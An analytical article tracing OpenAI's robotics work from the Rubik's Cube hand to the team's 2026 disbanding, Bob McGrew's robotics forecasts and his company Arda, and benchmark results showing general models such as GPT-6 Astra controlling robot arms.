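The robotics team had also varied only one task at a time, so the language researchers probably took from its work a general conviction that varied training produces more adaptable systems. McGrew names no technique that OpenAI took from the hand and used in a language model, and Zaremba mentions "plenty of insights for other projects" without giving examples.

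Zaremba was already managing other teams when he closed robotics, and he was later introduced on the Lex Fridman Podcast as the leader of OpenAI's language and code generation teams. Their work included Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on billions of lines of public code, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. He had moved from robotics, which had very little data, to a field with a great deal of it. McGrew stayed in research management, and by August 2023 Lonsdale was crediting him with work on the GPT models and the launch of ChatGPT, and with overseeing the image generator DALL-E.

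OpenAI said only that it had refocused the rest of the team on other projects. Ashvin Nair, who worked on robotics at OpenAI in 2017, later worked on its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. He may have left robotics well before the team closed, however. He has since become head of model development at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, and thinks language-model agents might become a trillion-dollar market before robotics reaches $10 billion.

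## McGrew's case for the return of robotics, and what has happened since

McGrew is more optimistic about robots than Nair. In 2015 he had wrongly forecast that robotics was about five years away, and in the December 2024 interview he said he now thought five years was right. Tubegraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, has one summary that says he expected widespread adoption in shops, warehouses and other workplaces, and another that adds it would be somewhat limited. He thought homes would take much longer, because they vary so much and a robot arm can hurt someone. His forecast therefore covers only workplaces and runs to the end of 2029, and many outcomes could count as widespread but somewhat limited adoption.

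The main technical obstacle he named was that simulators model rigid objects well but floppy ones, such as cloth and cardboard, poorly. He conceded that real-world demonstrations were so far the only approach that worked for a general-purpose robot, although he had helped direct a project that used none.

One of the summaries also lists reliability as an obstacle for robots, but McGrew raised it about 15 minutes earlier, while discussing software agents that buy things or send emails. He said that going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about ten times as much computing power, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes ten times as much again. Reliability matters at least as much on an assembly line, though he doesn't seem to have made the point about robots.

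### From one cube to many chores

By June 2025 he was bolder, telling Sequoia Capital that robotics was in the last stages of being a research problem and was months, or at most a few years, from commercial use. He said language models had made it much easier to describe a task to a robot, and strong vision encoders gave robots "a head start at doing generic tasks". His team had spent years on a Rubik's Cube, whereas Physical Intelligence, a start-up that trains general-purpose models for robots, could now spend months on a range of problems, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates.

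The old robot hand needed a new reward formula and more training for each new task. Language models let people describe tasks in words instead, but at first they could not control a robot's movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software carried them out. The next year, Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a written instruction and a camera image, it produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model. Anyone can ask it to try a new task by typing a new instruction.

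In Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), a pre-trained vision-language model interprets the camera images and the instruction about ten times a second, and a second module generates the movements. The vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can process alongside the words. Having learned from huge numbers of ordinary pictures, it can tell a mug from a bowl before it is trained on any robot data. Pre-training also eases the shortage of robot data that troubled Zaremba, because GR00T N1 learns from a large amount of general data and progressively smaller amounts specific to a given robot.

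The current version, GR00T 2, came out in November 2026. It uses recent video, the instruction and the robot's state to predict the next stretch of video and movement, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The robot carries out the predicted movements, and the process repeats. 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese industry report, gives Nvidia's results for 50 tasks that the model had not trained on with the robot being tested. With only an instruction, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. After five demonstrations of each task (less than three minutes of data) and about half an hour of further training on one graphics card, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

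McGrew was right that describing a task to a robot had become easy, but a robot given only a description failed more often than it succeeded. The training needed to teach it the rest changed more, falling from months on dozens of GPUs to half an hour on one.

His comparison with Physical Intelligence is looser. Turning a cube inside one five-fingered hand is a different kind of problem from picking things up with a simple gripper, and "solving" overstates the result here about as much as it did in OpenAI's 2019 announcement. RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks designed to overlap as little as possible with robot models' training data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model completes 28.0 per cent of them, according to figures from the AI company Runway in Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026). π0.5 dates from 2025 and the company's work has advanced since,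 but the result suggests that the model could do a narrower range of tasks than McGrew's examples implied.

### Arda

McGrew also told Sequoia Capital that it was "a very good time" to start a robotics company, and in 2025 he started one, Arda. It stayed out of public view until 20 October 2026, when it announced $232 million in funding. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*, reports a first round of $72 million, led by Accel and Founders Fund, and a second of $160 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, led by Altimeter, Accel and Khosla Ventures. 8VC, the firm of McGrew's former Palantir colleague Joe Lonsdale, also invested.

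Arda sells software for planning assembly lines staffed by people, and does not yet run robots. Its AI agent reads a product's design files, works out the order of assembly, writes the workers' instructions and lays out the stations. McGrew says it "does for manufacturing engineers what Claude or Cursor does for programmers." The next step is supposed to be automated lines that can be rearranged as quickly as human workers, and the eventual goal is "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas". Shenzhen is the Chinese city where much of the world's electronics industry is based.

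Arda's first customer was Anduril, an American weapons manufacturer. Anduril found that basic work instructions that used to take 10 hours now take 15 minutes, and that more complex engineering work takes about 2.5 hours instead of up to 30. Matt Grimm, one of Anduril's founders, said the company would be behind on its production goals without the software. Anduril has an interest in Arda's success, since it helped design the product and Founders Fund has invested in both companies. Its figures also measure only paperwork and planning, not whether robots can do the assembly.

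McGrew now has a large financial interest in his own forecast. He made the December 2024 version before he founded Arda, while he was still exploring what to do next. The company is harder to rule out as an influence on the June 2025 version, because he founded it that year and was speaking to a venture capital firm.

### OpenAI tries again

OpenAI had meanwhile gone back to robotics. In May 2024, *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group* (Oitzman, 2024) reported that the company was hiring an engineer to train models for "our partners' robots". One partner was Figure, a humanoid robot maker in which OpenAI had invested. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI, and OpenAI began building more of its own equipment.

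That month OpenAI started a laboratory in San Francisco to collect the data its first team had lacked. By January 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, according to 凤凰网, using remote-controlled robot arms to fold clothes or put bread in a toaster. Early tasks had included putting a rubber duck in a cup. This work was close to what Zaremba had told Biewald he would do if he were starting a robotics company. OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California.

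OpenAI was hiring for much more than data collection. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) counted 27 robotics jobs on the company's website on 19 September 2026, up from 11 in May. The openings included roles for gear designers, engineers to work on the motors in robot joints, and a supply-chain manager to prepare for mass production. Sam Altman aimed to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, found the company's booth empty at a robotics conference in Austin. OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the researchers into its main research group under Mark Chen, McGrew's successor. The hardware and applied robotics staff went to a division under Greg Brockman. OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its work on robots, and it was still advertising robotics jobs the next day.

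The company explained that its researchers had begun the year expecting to build robot intelligence on Sora, its video generator, much as Zaremba had suggested in 2021. Then general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change to mean that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

Money may have mattered too. OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests". But cost alone would not explain why the company kept the researchers on robotics and put them next to the people who train its general models, when in 2020 it had moved its robotics researchers to other subjects.

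### General models at the controls

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as a tool for using computers, programming, science and office work. Within days people had connected it to robot arms. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a typical setup, with a simulated two-armed robot. Astra receives images from three cameras and the measured joint positions. For each arm it replies with a target position in metres, a target orientation, and a command to open or close the gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arms towards the targets for up to 0.4 seconds, and then Astra gets new images and decides again.

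Nvidia's Astranomy study, published in October, tested Astra on RoboLab-120 in two ways. In the direct version, Astra chose one action after another. In the agent version, it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it could keep a record of what it had tried and check the results. The table also includes scores from other developers, who used different set-ups, so small differences between scores mean little.

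| Controller | Type | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agent | General | 74.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | General | 66.3% |
| Lakeside | Specialized | 51.0% |
| Praxis-1 | Specialized | 46.2% |
| π0.5 | Specialized | 28.0% |

The lead over specialized models is too large to be a quirk of the set-up, and it has grown since. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey from November 2026, reports 85.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which moved the arm by writing Python code, without ready-made skills for grasping or placing.

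Speed is a bigger problem than the success rate. In the direct version, each of Astra's decisions took 18.56 seconds on average. A simulator can pause while the model thinks, but a conveyor belt keeps moving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that tests should run in real time for this reason. The agent version was also expensive. Techkoll puts it at $36.40 per attempt, against $1.96 for the direct version, so Nvidia paid nearly 19 times as much to raise the success rate by 8.5 percentage points.

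Costs depend heavily on how the model is used, however. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 737 of 800 simulated tasks (92 per cent) that required it to remember earlier events, at an average of 39 cents each. The best specialized model on the public leaderboard completed 60.8 per cent. A general model can also write the robot's control program in advance, so the robot should not have to wait for the model before every movement. In Nvidia's ASPIRE system, Astra writes a program, runs it, finds out why it failed and repairs it. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that this method succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts on a set of 80 simulated tasks.

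Astra did much worse when a task depended on precise contact. When a group named RoboCurve tested it on a robot arm, it put a block in place in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found the same weakness on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, although Astra had the best average score of all the models tested. On tasks that measured generalization, Astra succeeded 30.5 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as either of the next two models, both specialized. On precision tasks it succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.75 and 20.42 per cent for those two models.

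General models have improved since those September results. In Anthropic's own tests in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, against 29.8 per cent for Astra. The average does not show how much of the gain came from precision tasks. Anthropic also showed Claude solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot arm.

For now, the best results on delicate tasks come from training robots specifically for those tasks. Nvidia used reinforcement learning on physical robots to reach success rates of 94 per cent at plugging in cables and 96 per cent at plugging in chargers. Simulation, which McGrew's team used to train Dactyl, also helps. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables.

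Factories may well use both kinds of model. In November Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had sorted metal parts at two Mercedes plants with a 96 per cent success rate. One model followed the production process and judged progress, while another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. The plants are the sort of workplace McGrew had in mind, but the trial covered only one task, and Google has not published the cost or how often the robot breaks down over long periods.

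### Who gets to build the robots

McGrew's claim that general models would unlock robotics has held up well, and events have gone further than he described. In 2025 he expected robotics companies to build on models from the frontier labs, the companies with the most capable general AI. He thought robotics was "far enough away" for those labs to leave room for others. Less than a year and a half later, a frontier lab's general model was beating specialized models in simulation, and OpenAI, his former employer, had reorganized in response.

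This makes McGrew's other claim, that separate robotics companies have room to succeed, harder to defend. In the same interview he recalled that finance companies had once trained special models on their own data, and that the next generation of GPT was better than all of them. The RoboLab results look similar. Physical Intelligence and Skild, the two companies he named as well placed, are the most exposed because their main product is a general-purpose model for controlling robots.

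Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has given a reason to expect otherwise. O'Shei (2026) summarizes his point in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*: companies working on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce. McGrew is sceptical of most proprietary data, which he calls "embodied labor", because he thinks AI can now redo the work that went into it, for instance by phoning a competitor's customers. But finding out how a particular plug resists being pushed into a particular socket requires trying it with a robot on site.

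Tedrake's argument is strongest for delicate assembly, where general models are weakest. But a large stock of data may not remain an advantage for long. If a model needs only five demonstrations to learn a new job, as GR00T 2 did, a rival with access to a factory can collect them in an afternoon. The lasting advantage would then be access to the factory and the ability to keep its machines running. Robots will probably also need small, fast models of their own, since Astra is too large to run on board and an internet connection can fail.

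Investors still back independent robotics companies, though their confidence doesn't show that these companies have customers. 宋 (2026) notes in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that in the months before OpenAI dissolved its team, the robot maker NEURA announced up to $1.4 billion in funding and Figure arranged to use as many as 100,000 GPUs.

Arda is in a safer position than the companies McGrew praised. He told Sequoia Capital that start-ups should work in areas that require a deep understanding of something outside the model, because a frontier lab will not train a model for each customer's small problem. Planning Anduril's assembly lines fits that description. If OpenAI or Google ends up making the best model for controlling robots, Arda can presumably buy it.
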